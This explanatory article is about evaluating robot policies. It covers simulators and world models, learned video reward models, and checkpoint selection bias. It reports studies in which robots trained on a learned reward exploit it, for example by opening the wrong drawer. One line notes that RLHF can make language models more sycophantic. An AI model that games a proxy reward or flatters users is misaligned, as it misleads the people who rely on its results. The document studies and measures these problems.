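A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 18% of the time, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91%. This narrows the gap between them without changing their order. The order can also change. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), when the researchers cut the number of computing steps per image to two, the policy Octo scored higher than OpenVLA in some models, although OpenVLA does better on the real robot.

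A model can also predict the correct success rate but be wrong about what happens. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares seven world models with a reference environment. In one example, the robot fails while putting an object down, but the model shows it failing on the way there. In another, moving a basket makes the robot fail almost every time, but the model still predicts success. An engineer who used these videos to decide what to fix would work on the wrong problem.

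Ariq and Ahmad show that a learned model can rank policies well and yet may not be accurate enough to train them. They used two simulated walking and running tasks as the "real" environment, with 45 policies for each. Their model ordered about 98% of policy pairs correctly on the first task and 90% on the second. They then trained ten policies per task a little further inside the model. Average returns in the "real" environment fell by 22 points on the first task, where the best of the 45 policies scored about 116, and by 29 points on the second, where the best scored about 171.

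### The case for simulated tests and its critics

The strongest argument for simulated tests is that they save time. Building a new PolaRiS scene takes less than 20 minutes of human effort, and the computer can then run as many trials as needed.

Simulated tests are also easier to repeat. When OpenAI reran its 2018 block-turning policy on the real hand a year later, the median number of successes fell from 13 to 2. The policy was identical, but the hardware had changed. In a simulator, an engineer can keep the old version of the software and run the same test again.

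Some tests are too dangerous to run first on real hardware, so Choromanski and colleagues edited images to add hazards and observed the policy's behaviour in the world model. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors lying on the keyboard. The researchers reproduced both behaviours with real robots and props. In *MANIGUARD*, one policy also knocked over the same object in simulation and reality, although the violation rates did not match. Simulation therefore seems useful for finding dangerous behaviour, but its estimates of how often that behaviour occurs need checking on real robots.

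*Position*, a 2024 critique of robot simulation, argues that scaling up simulators is neither necessary nor sufficient for robots that can handle objects in everyday settings. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn gains in a simulated score into real improvement. This difficulty is more serious than an occasional ranking mistake, because engineers who keep adjusting a policy to raise its simulated score are likely to end up with one that exploits the simulator's errors, as the sliding robots did.

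*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a way to make real tests easier to scale. Evaluators at different laboratories each choose their own tasks and compare two policies at a time, and the organisers combine the results into a ranking. This covers a much wider range of scenes than one laboratory could, and several newer simulators use RoboArena's results as their reference.

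The two approaches can also be combined. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a few real trials to correct many simulated ones:

estimated real success = average over many simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) over a few paired trials

In a hypothetical example, a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 other set-ups, each tested both in simulation and on the real robot, it succeeds 78% and 60% of the time, respectively. Subtracting this 18-point gap from 80% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 62%.

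How much the simulator helps depends on how well its outcomes match the real ones in individual trials. If the policy fails on the real robot every time it fails in simulation, the standard error of the estimate is 5.6 points, about what 77 real trials would give, compared with 6.9 from the 50 real trials alone. If the simulated and real outcomes are unrelated across set-ups, the standard error rises to 9.2 points, and the engineer would do better to use only the real trials.

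## A drawer-opening robot trained on a learned reward model

A simulator tracks how far each drawer is open, so it can reward a robot for opening the right one. On a real robot, someone has to fit a sensor to the drawer or score every attempt by eye. Many engineers instead use a *learned reward model*, a neural network that takes camera video and a written instruction and outputs a score. The goal-image reward for the robot hand was an earlier version of this, but it needed new photographs for each task.

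A learned reward is a proxy for the intended task, so a policy may earn it without doing the task. The usual warning sign is that training reward keeps rising while test success falls. In the drawer experiment, training reward and test success both rose, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer far more often.

### How reward models score video

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) adapted a four-billion-parameter vision-language model to score videos of robots. The model, also called Robometer, takes an instruction and eight frames spread across a video. For each frame it estimates the progress made so far, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the task is complete.

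Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on over a million recordings, mostly of 21 kinds of robot. In a successful demonstration, the target for progress rises steadily, so a frame 30% of the way through has a target of 0.3. A failed attempt has no obvious target, because the robot may get halfway and then drop the object. They therefore also trained the model to predict which of two videos does the task better. Some pairs contrast a success with a failure. Others include a video of a different task, or one that runs partly backwards so that the robot seems to undo its work.

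*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that gives each attempt a single score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Most public robot recordings show successes, so the group created failures from them by cutting videos short or changing the instruction. On 2,831 examples checked by people, the larger version of the model was off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error of 22 models. On a real robot arm, training with the model's scores raised the success rate at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the reward.

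Both groups tried to train their models to penalise handling the wrong object, and Robometer seemed better at it. In one real-robot training run by Liang and colleagues, RoboReward wrongly gave 45 attempts its top score, often when the robot had picked up something other than the bowl it was meant to move. Robometer made no such mistakes in its own run.

### Training a robot to open the middle drawer

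Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. The group counted a failed attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. Most of the other failures achieved little. These labels came from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward model never received.

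The robot used a diffusion policy that was first trained on demonstrations, without any learned reward. PPO then adjusted all 252 million parameters of the network that generates the robot's actions. Each training run had 5,040 attempts, in 40 rounds of 126. At the end of each attempt, the policy received a reward equal to Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame.

For the control, Luo and colleagues kept the starting policy, algorithm and amount of practice the same but took the reward from the simulator. This reward was the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm, capped at 1. They trained five policies with each reward and tested every final policy on the same 512 random seeds. They also did three runs with RoboReward and three with Robometer's published training recipe.

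Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Reward in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| Robometer, published recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
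| Simulator's measurement (control) | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Training on Robometer raised success and wrong-drawer failures by about the same amount. Training on the control reward raised success at least as much, and its small change in wrong-drawer failures could be due to chance. These failures rose by at least 9.2 points in every Robometer run and by no more than 4.1 points in any control run. Three more runs with each reward showed the same clear separation. Only the reward differed between the two groups, so these results are strong evidence that Robometer's scores caused the extra failures.

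An engineer following the usual measures would not have noticed a problem. The average Robometer score in the tests rose from 0.32 to about 0.46, and the success rate rose from 17% to 27%. Neither measure isolates wrong-drawer openings. Robometer gives them credit, and the success rate groups them with all other failures, whose combined rate fell.

The success rate also includes attempts in which the robot opens both drawers. In about half of the extra successes across all eight Robometer runs (5.1 of 10.0 points), the robot also pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. In the control runs, it did so in about a quarter (3.7 of 14.5 points).

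Robometer's published recipe has another weakness. It penalizes the robot for each step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, this rule would have stopped 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes, so the robot would often receive a smaller total penalty for opening the wrong drawer.

### The same policies on a real arm

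Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training, using a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each row of the table covers 120 trials. For the trained policies, that is 40 trials for each of three training runs per reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
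| Control | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training on Robometer, the real robot opened the wrong drawer more often than it succeeded. Its rate of wrong-drawer failures was 14.2 points higher than the control's, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Their success rates were too close to tell apart, so an engineer who compared only success would have had little reason to prefer the control.

### Why both outcomes became more common

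Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises moving away from the initial policy. Let τ stand for a rollout, r(τ) for its reward and π₀ for the initial policy. Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

E[ r(τ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the old ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the policy could assign any probability to each rollout, the best choice would be

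π(τ) = π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β) / M

M is the average of e^(r/β) over the initial policy's rollouts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Each rollout therefore becomes more or less likely according to the exponential of its reward. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and a larger shift towards high rewards. For a whole class of outcomes, such as wrong-drawer failures,

new share = initial share × (average of e^(r/β) within the class) / M

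We can work this out for the drawer. Of the 512 initial trials, 88 were successes, 72 were wrong-drawer failures and 352 were other failures. Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. For simplicity, suppose every rollout receives the average score of its class, and let β = 0.5 (an invented value).

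| Outcome | Initial share | Score | e^(score/0.5) | Initial share × exponential | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.618 | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.476 | 22.9% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47.4% |

The products add up to M = 2.08, and dividing each by M gives the last column. Successes gain 12.5 points and wrong-drawer failures gain 8.8, while low-scoring failures become less common. Even with β = 0.1, which allows a much larger shift, the robot would still open the wrong drawer in about 37% of its attempts, while succeeding in about 61% and failing in other ways in about 2%.

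When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all rollouts. Wrong-drawer failures averaged a reward of 0.61, compared with 0.32 overall, so they became more common even though successes scored slightly higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs.

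The group's own calculation used the individual scores of all 512 rollouts and set β to match the rise in reward that training achieved. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The measured rises over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. We should not expect an exact match, because the formula can only redistribute behaviour that the initial policy already produced, while real training can also create new behaviour.

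Luo and colleagues tracked the shift directly in another study, with a different cabinet layout and a starting policy that already had some training on learned rewards. They compared the same seeds before and after five Robometer runs, for a total of 2,560 pairs. In 302 pairs, a failure classed as "other" became a success, and in 189 such a failure became a wrong-drawer failure.

Stronger optimisation can, however, lower the success rate. In further experiments, the group froze the diffusion network and trained only a small selector, which chose one of 24 fixed sets of starting noise. In all five drawer runs with Robometer, the robot ended up opening the wrong drawer in at least 75% of trials. Success fell in every run, although in two of them the drop could be chance. The highest-scoring noise sets in these runs mostly led to the wrong drawer, so choosing them more often also displaced successes.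 An ordinary success test would probably have revealed this problem.

### An overall accuracy that hid the mistake

Engineers normally check whether a reward model separates successes from failures before using it. One common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model scores 1 and a random one 0.5. On the initial policy's rollouts, Robometer had a high overall AUROC of 0.850, but only 0.539, close to chance, when successes were compared with wrong-drawer failures alone.

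The overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for the two kinds of failure. Wrong-drawer failures made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, and the AUROC between successes and the other failures was 0.914:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its AUROC on those failures would have been 0, but its overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. The overall figure can be high despite mistakes on the few difficult failures because there are many more easy ones. Training then makes the difficult failures more common.

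To find out what Robometer's scores failed to capture, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", nearly all the scores dropped to about 0.01, so the scores depend on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). Robometer's score therefore depends on whether the robot opens a drawer, but hardly on which drawer the instruction names.

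The problem also occurs in tasks other than opening drawers. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, made 500 simulated videos of a robot moving one of two visible objects, and paired each video with a correct instruction and one naming the other object. Robometer's progress estimates rose in almost perfect order with the correct instruction, but they still rose during about 76% of the video with the wrong one. The named object did have some effect on the score, since the average peak with the wrong instruction was 0.37 below the average final score with the correct one.

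### Low average error and high regret

Lee and colleagues argue that a more accurate reward model leads to a better policy. On three simulated tasks, they found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos and the success of the policy trained with it. This is useful evidence for choosing between reward models. But success was also rising in the drawer experiment, so a comparison based on success alone could miss the fault.

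In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) compare a reward model's average error with the *regret* of the policy trained on it, meaning how far that policy falls short of the best one under the true reward. They prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. However, for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have an error that low and still lead to a policy with large regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises moving away from the initial policy.

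According to Fluri and colleagues, the main cause is that training changes the distribution of the data. In the drawer example, suppose that a wrong-drawer failure should score 0, but the reward model gives it 0.61 on average. When such failures make up 14% of rollouts, they add about 0.09 to the model's average error. After training raises their share to 25%, they add about 0.15, even though the reward model has not changed.

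### Predicting the fault before training

An engineer can check a reward model before training on it, because the formula uses only the initial policy's rollouts. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting one set of rollouts from the initial policy, labelling each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scoring all of them with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they might replace, training will probably make those failures more common. In their studies, the check used between 120 and 512 rollouts, while one training run used 5,040. On a real robot, a person can label the videos by hand.

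They tested this on a second task, in which the arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or a nearly identical red, sat next to the bright red one. The initial policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked each cube equally often, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. Robometer also favoured one position, as these average scores show.

| Cube stacked | From the upper position | From the lower position |
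|---|---|---|
| Bright red target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

With the target in the upper position and the near-red decoy in the lower one, a wrong stack scores 0.67 and a correct one 0.55, so the group predicted more wrong stacks. With the cubes swapped, a wrong stack scores 0.52 and a correct one 0.73, and the group predicted no increase in wrong stacks. They also predicted no increase if training mixed near-red and blue decoys with the target in the upper position, because Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube very low scores. The next table shows results from three Robometer runs for each arrangement, tested on 128 seeds per decoy colour.

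| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in upper position, near-red decoy | increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in lower position, near-red decoy | no increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target in upper position, near-red or blue decoy | no increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, training on the simulator's own success signal removed the wrong stacks, so Robometer had again caused the increase. In the other two arrangements, training on Robometer also raised success above 80%.

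These results depend on comparing wrong stacks with correct ones. The drawer rule, which compares wrong stacks with all rollouts, would have given two false alarms. With the target in the lower position, for example, wrong stacks scored 0.52 and the average rollout 0.34, yet the wrong stacks disappeared. Luo and colleagues chose the right comparison because they had noticed that the policy was choosing between two positions. An engineer with a less familiar policy might not know which rollouts to compare.

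The check was correct in all nine comparisons across the two tasks, and the group made seven of those predictions before training. It also gives a warning on real video. In 120 trials of the initial drawer policy, scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall. The check requires someone to think of the harmful outcome in advance, because that kind of failure has to be labeled.

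### Scoring the video with other objects put back

Wrong-drawer failures earned reward because the robot had moved an object that the instruction did not name. Luo and colleagues removed this reward by changing the images after each simulated attempt. For each of the eight frames, they restored the simulator's state, moved the objects not named in the instruction back to their starting positions, and rendered a new image. Robometer then scored the new images with the original instruction. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer in its original position and the middle one still closed.

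This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. After training on the new scores, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, much the same as in the control. On the real arm, the new policies succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

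Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back. Training under a simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the 88 initial successes, the robot had nudged another drawer at least that far.

Putting objects back does not teach the robot to leave them alone. If it opens the middle drawer but damages something else on the way, the damage does not show in the new images and the robot still gets full reward. This did no extra harm in the drawer task, where the robot disturbed the upper drawer about as often as it did under the control reward. A task with fragile objects nearby would need a separate penalty for damaging them.

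The method also needs a simulator that can restore a scene exactly, so it cannot correct the rewards of a robot that learns on real hardware. A possible alternative is Hu and colleagues' system, which uses a general vision-language model to inspect a recorded video more closely and revise Robometer's progress estimates. When instructions named the wrong object, the revision reduced the share of the video with rising progress estimates from 76% to about 9%. Hu and colleagues did not test the system on the drawer task.

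### Two tasks and one type of policy

Luo and colleagues studied two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward, and tested only the drawer task on a real arm. They used single-task diffusion policies, which were small enough to train many times, and did not test the larger vision-language-action models. The basic formula does not depend on the type of policy, but a different policy would start with a different mix of failures, and its training might create more new behaviour.

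The starting policies were also weak. Wrong-drawer failures scored well above average mainly because most other rollouts scored so low. A stronger policy might succeed 80% of the time, open the wrong drawer 14% of the time and fail in other ways 6% of the time. With the same scores for each outcome, its overall average would be about 0.61, the same as the average for wrong-drawer failures. The formula would then predict almost no increase in these failures under a strong penalty, although training on Robometer would do little to remove them either.

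## Choosing which saved version of a policy to test and report

A policy can get worse during training, because each update changes the whole network. Engineers therefore save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and choose one to use. Many test them all and keep the one with the highest score. This is a sensible way to choose, but on average the highest score overestimates how well that checkpoint performs, even if the test uses a real robot, suitable starting positions and a correct definition of success.

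*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) describes three rules for choosing a policy that common software libraries use. The simplest returns the last policy, and is the default in Stable-Baselines3. Another keeps the policy with the highest average return over recent training episodes. This takes no extra robot time, but the average mixes episodes from several successive policies, so a policy produced by a bad update can still have a high average because of the good episodes just before it. The third rule runs separate test episodes at intervals and keeps the policy that does best in them.

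The group trained PPO on seven simulated tasks with 30 random seeds each. They estimated every policy's true return from 500 starting states, separate from those used for choosing, and scored each rule by

accuracy = (return of chosen policy − lowest return so far) / (best return so far − lowest return so far)

If the worst policy returned 100, the best 300 and the chosen one 250, the accuracy of the choice would be 0.75. The usual selection rules could choose a policy considerably worse than the best one from training. Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend testing policies in separate episodes and limiting the computing time this uses.

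### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose there are k checkpoints. Let μᵢ be the true success rate of checkpoint i, and Xᵢ its score in a limited number of trials. Each score is right on average, so E[Xᵢ] = μᵢ. The highest score is at least as large as each individual score:

max(X₁, …, X_k) ≥ Xᵢ for every i

Taking the average of both sides over chance events gives E[max(X₁, …, X_k)] ≥ μᵢ for every i. This includes the best checkpoint, so

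E[ max(X₁, …, X_k) ] ≥ max(μ₁, …, μ_k)

The average top score equals the highest true success rate among the checkpoints only if one of the truly best checkpoints is certain to get the top score. Otherwise, another checkpoint sometimes scores higher by luck, which raises the average top score above every checkpoint's true rate.

For example, suppose that 20 checkpoints all truly succeed half the time, and an engineer tries each one 10 times. A single checkpoint has a 94.5% chance of scoring 7 or less. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.945²⁰, or about 32%, so the best score is 8 or more about 68% of the time. The average best score is the sum of the chances that it reaches at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 10. The first five chances are practically 1, which gives

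5 + 1.00 + 0.98 + 0.68 + 0.19 + 0.02 ≈ 7.9

The engineer would typically report a success rate of nearly 80% for a policy that works half the time.

Choosing the top scorer is still worthwhile when the checkpoints differ in true success rate. If one of the 20 has a true rate of 80% and the others 50%, the best one is chosen about 54% of the time (breaking ties at random), compared with 5% when choosing at random. The chosen checkpoint's true success rate then averages about 66%, but its measured success rate averages 85%, which is higher than the true rate of even the best checkpoint.

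### Fresh trials and confidence intervals

To remove the bias, the engineer can run the chosen checkpoint in new trials and report only those. The new trials had no influence on the choice, so on average their score equals the checkpoint's true success rate. In the first example, that would be 5 out of 10. However, the bias returns if the engineer is disappointed by the new score and tests the runner-up, then the next checkpoint, until one does well.

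Fresh trials are still subject to chance. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval. For a measured success rate p in n trials, the 95% interval is

{ p + z²/2n ± z √[ p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ] } / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The table gives this interval for two measured success rates. The last column gives the average best score among 20 checkpoints that each have a true success rate of 50%.

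| Trials per checkpoint | Interval if 50% succeed | Interval if 80% succeed | Average best of 20 equal checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% | 49% to 94% | 79% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 67% to 89% | 63% |
| 200 | 43% to 57% | 74% to 85% | 57% |

More trials per checkpoint reduce both problems, but testing 20 checkpoints 200 times each takes 4,000 trials. Testing each checkpoint 10 times to choose the best, then running that one another 200 times, takes only 400.

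Calculating a 95% confidence interval from the winner's original trials doesn't correct for having used those trials to pick the winner. In the example with 10 trials each, the winner has 9 or 10 successes about 19% of the time. Even the interval for 9 successes starts at 60%, so both intervals exclude the true rate of 50%, which should happen only about 5% of the time.

### Policies optimised over a few simulated settings

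The same inequality applies when a learning algorithm searches for the policy that scores best in a few simulator settings. The policies correspond to checkpoints, and the settings correspond to trials.

Suppose friction is either low or high, with equal probability. Policy A returns 100 with low friction and 0 with high friction, policy B does the reverse, and policy C returns 60 with both. C is the best policy, since A and B average only 50. But if training uses one randomly drawn setting, either A or B will score highest, with 100. With two settings, the draws match half the time, and the highest score is again 100. Otherwise, C scores highest, with 60. The highest score therefore averages 80 with two settings and 75 with three, and it approaches the true maximum of 60 as the number of settings grows.

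Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, brought this idea into robot learning under the name *simulation optimization bias*. They used it to decide when a policy had trained on enough randomised simulators. Let J(θ) be the average return of a policy with weights θ over all possible settings, and Jₙ(θ) its average over n sampled settings. For a candidate policy θ_c, they define

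G(θ_c) = max J(θ) − J(θ_c)

The maximum is over all policies, so G measures how far the candidate falls short of the best one. Optimisation researchers had called this quantity the optimality gap since the 1990s. It is also the same as the regret from the study of learned rewards when the true score is the average over simulators.

Nobody can calculate max J(θ), because that would require the best policy for every possible setting. But the inequality gives E[max Jₙ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ), so replacing the unknown maximum with the highest score on sampled settings overestimates G on average. Overestimating G is safer for a stopping rule than underestimating it, because it makes training continue longer.

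Their algorithm, SPOTA, works as follows:

1. It trains a candidate policy on a set of randomly drawn simulators.
2. It draws several new sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate's weights.
3. It compares the candidate with each reference policy on that reference's simulators, using the same starting states and sensor noise for both.
4. It averages the differences in return and calculates an upper confidence limit for the average. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, training ends. Otherwise the algorithm repeats the process with more simulators.

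The new simulators are essential because a reference policy would have little or no advantage on the simulators used to train the candidate, and the estimated gap would be close to zero.

Muratore and colleagues show that the estimate is not too low on average, provided that each reference policy is the best possible for its simulators. They also write that it cannot be too low, which their derivation does not establish. In practice, training may stop short of the best policy, so the candidate sometimes beats the reference and the difference between them is negative. Muratore and colleagues set these negative differences to zero, which pushes the estimate back up. The method also uses a lot of simulation. With ten reference policies and sets of equal size, only one simulator in eleven would help to train the policy that the robot uses.

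In tests on a simulated arm that balances a ball on a plate, the policy trained with SPOTA coped with a wider range of conditions, such as delays and an off-centre ball, than one trained in a single fixed simulator. It also lost less performance when moved to a different physics engine. The confidence limit does not cover that second test, and would not cover a real robot, because it holds only if new conditions come from the same distribution as the training simulators.

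### How recent robot studies choose and report

Hu and colleagues' system, ARS, can also estimate progress from a recorded video without a reward model's estimates to revise. They used these estimates to decide which recorded actions a robot policy should imitate. They trained each policy for 30,000 steps on ten simulated tasks and tested it every 2,000 steps with 1,000 rollouts. For each of three training runs, they chose the checkpoint with the highest success rate, then reported the average of those rates. They state that they used the same evaluation set to choose checkpoints and to report results. They also give the final checkpoints' success rates, so readers can see how choosing the best checkpoint affected the results.

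| What chose the training data | Average of the best checkpoints | Average of the final checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| ARS (Hu's system) | 57.9 ± 0.4% | 51.6 ± 1.4% |
| TOPReward, larger version | 47.6 ± 0.7% | 40.5 ± 2.9% |
| Robometer | 46.8 ± 0.9% | 42.1 ± 2.3% |
| Nothing (all recorded actions) | 44.2 ± 0.3% | 40.1 ± 1.8% |

ARS leads clearly in both columns, so its advantage does not depend on the choice of checkpoint. TOPReward leads Robometer at the peaks but not at the end, so second place does depend on that choice, although the differences between the two are small enough to be due to chance.

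Most of the 6.3-point drop for ARS probably reflects real changes in the policy. With 1,000 independent rollouts, the standard error is about 1.6 points. If all 15 checkpoints were equally good, the best would score about 2.7 points too high on average. The actual overestimate is likely to be smaller, because the early checkpoints were presumably worse and unlikely to score highest. A fresh test of the chosen checkpoints would show how much of the drop is real.

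The standard deviations across the three runs, shown after the ± signs, are also much smaller for the peak scores. Choosing the best score tends to reduce the spread because it discards low scores from unlucky checkpoints. In the example of 20 equal checkpoints, the standard deviation is 1.6 successes for a single score and 0.8 for the best score. Peak scores can therefore make the training method look more repeatable than it is.

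Hu and colleagues also tested a real robot that fastened three screws on the back of a washing machine. Instead of choosing a checkpoint for each version, they used the one at 200,000 steps for all of them, and ran 200 trials of each. The policy trained only to imitate demonstrations succeeded in 58.0% of trials (95% interval 51% to 65%), and the best version of ARS succeeded in 81.5% (76% to 86%). Each version was trained only once, so the intervals do not account for variation between training runs.

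Papers in this field commonly report the success rate of the best checkpoint. Hu and colleagues did so, following LIBERO and robomimic. Robomimic is a set of tasks and software for learning from demonstrations that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) presented in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. For policies that received exact object positions, its standard procedure tests 40 checkpoints from each training run with 50 rollouts each, takes the highest success rate in each run, and averages these over three runs. If all 40 checkpoints had a true success rate of 50%, this procedure would report about 65%.

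*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) tests six finalists on four tasks, with 100 scenarios per task, and reports the winner's scores. The paper states that its intervals do not correct for this choice. A later checkpoint had only three fewer successes than the winner in the 400 scenarios, a difference far too small to show which was better.

Choosing the best-scoring version inflates the reported score less when the number of trials is very large. In *A General Peg-in-Hole Assembly Policy Based on Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Kramberger and Bodenhagen (2025) trained a simulated arm in 8,192 copies of a scene, each with the hole in a different pose. In some runs performance dropped after the policy had learned the task, and they confirm that they kept the best model instead of the last. Even at a success rate of 50%, the standard error over 8,192 attempts would be about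 half a percentage point, so luck could hardly have raised the best model's score.

That score has a different weakness in that Liu and colleagues measured success in the training environments. To check the policy on a real robot, they measured the position of the hole, let the policy produce a movement in simulation, and replayed that movement on the arm. The peg went in, but the policy never had to respond to the real robot's errors.

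### Policies that learn from demonstrations

A policy trained purely by imitation has no training reward. Its training curve shows a *loss*, which measures how far its actions differ from a demonstrator's. In a simple version,

loss = average of ‖ π(s) − a ‖² over the recorded states s and actions a

Engineers often set aside some demonstrations and calculate the loss on them, which is called the validation loss. In most of machine learning, a rising validation loss is a sign that the model is memorising its training examples, so the usual advice is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

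This works less well for robots because the loss covers only states that the demonstrator visited. Small errors can carry the robot into other states, where the loss does not measure its behavior. The loss also gives equal weight to errors of very different importance. A 5 mm error may be harmless while the gripper crosses the table but make it miss the object when grasping.

Mandlekar and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had a success rate 50 to 100% lower than that of the best-performing checkpoint. The highest measured success rate slightly overstates that checkpoint's true rate, which exaggerates the gap, but luck alone could not explain losing at least half the successes.

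Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024) describes a similar result for a policy that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The team trained the policy three times and tested selected checkpoints on 500 episodes.

| Training steps | Validation loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.041 | 40% |
| 50,000 | 0.097 | 63% |
| 90,000 | 0.056 | 51% |

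The checkpoint with the lowest loss was the least successful of these three. On a second task, in which two arms pass a cube between them, the success rate rose from 53% to 62% while the loss fell by only 2%. The article concludes that loss and success are uncorrelated, but a few checkpoints on two tasks can't establish that, and in the table the success rate rises with the loss. The results are still good evidence against relying on the loss alone.

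Telrandhe and Sharma also saw validation loss rise as their low-cost arm improved. Between 20,000 and 70,000 training steps, the validation loss of its first pick-and-place policy rose from 0.26 to 0.30. Over that period the robot went from approaching the cube without grasping it, to grasping it unreliably at 40,000 steps, to finishing the task unaided at 60,000. They attribute this to the cube, tray and workspace always being the same, so that fitting those particular movements more closely helped the robot even as it made the policy worse at predicting unseen demonstrations. This observation comes from one training run, and they give no success counts for these checkpoints, so it does not measure how strongly validation loss and task success are related.

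One recommendation is to choose the checkpoint by watching the robot. Hugging Face similarly recommends running a few short tests during training to see which new parts of the task the robot has learned. After 20,000 training steps, one of its robots could pick up a cup but not place it. It could place the cup after 30,000 steps and pick up an apple after 40,000. A handful of attempts can show this kind of progress, whereas telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes hundreds.

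*RACE* (2026) ranks checkpoints so that fewer need testing. It compares each checkpoint's actions with those in a reference set of successful recordings, and allows larger differences where the recordings themselves vary. Its rankings followed real success more closely than average prediction error did. Adding successful robot rollouts to the reference set raised the correlation with success from 0.83 to 0.92. The score only ranks checkpoints and cannot show whether a robot would recover from its own mistakes, so the chosen checkpoints still need trials.

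Testing fewer checkpoints in this way also reduces the selection bias. If only the three top-ranked of the 20 equal checkpoints were tested, the best score would average 6.3 out of 10 instead of 7.9.

### Ten successes out of ten

A fresh test gives a fair measure of performance only under the conditions it uses. Telrandhe and Sharma's later placing policy did much better in separate trials (10 out of 10) than in continuous operation (28 out of 47). The samples are small, and the 95% intervals for the success rate are wide, at 72% to 100% for the separate trials and 45% to 72% for continuous operation. But if the 38 successes had been distributed at random among the 57 attempts, all 10 separate trials would have succeeded only about 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real.

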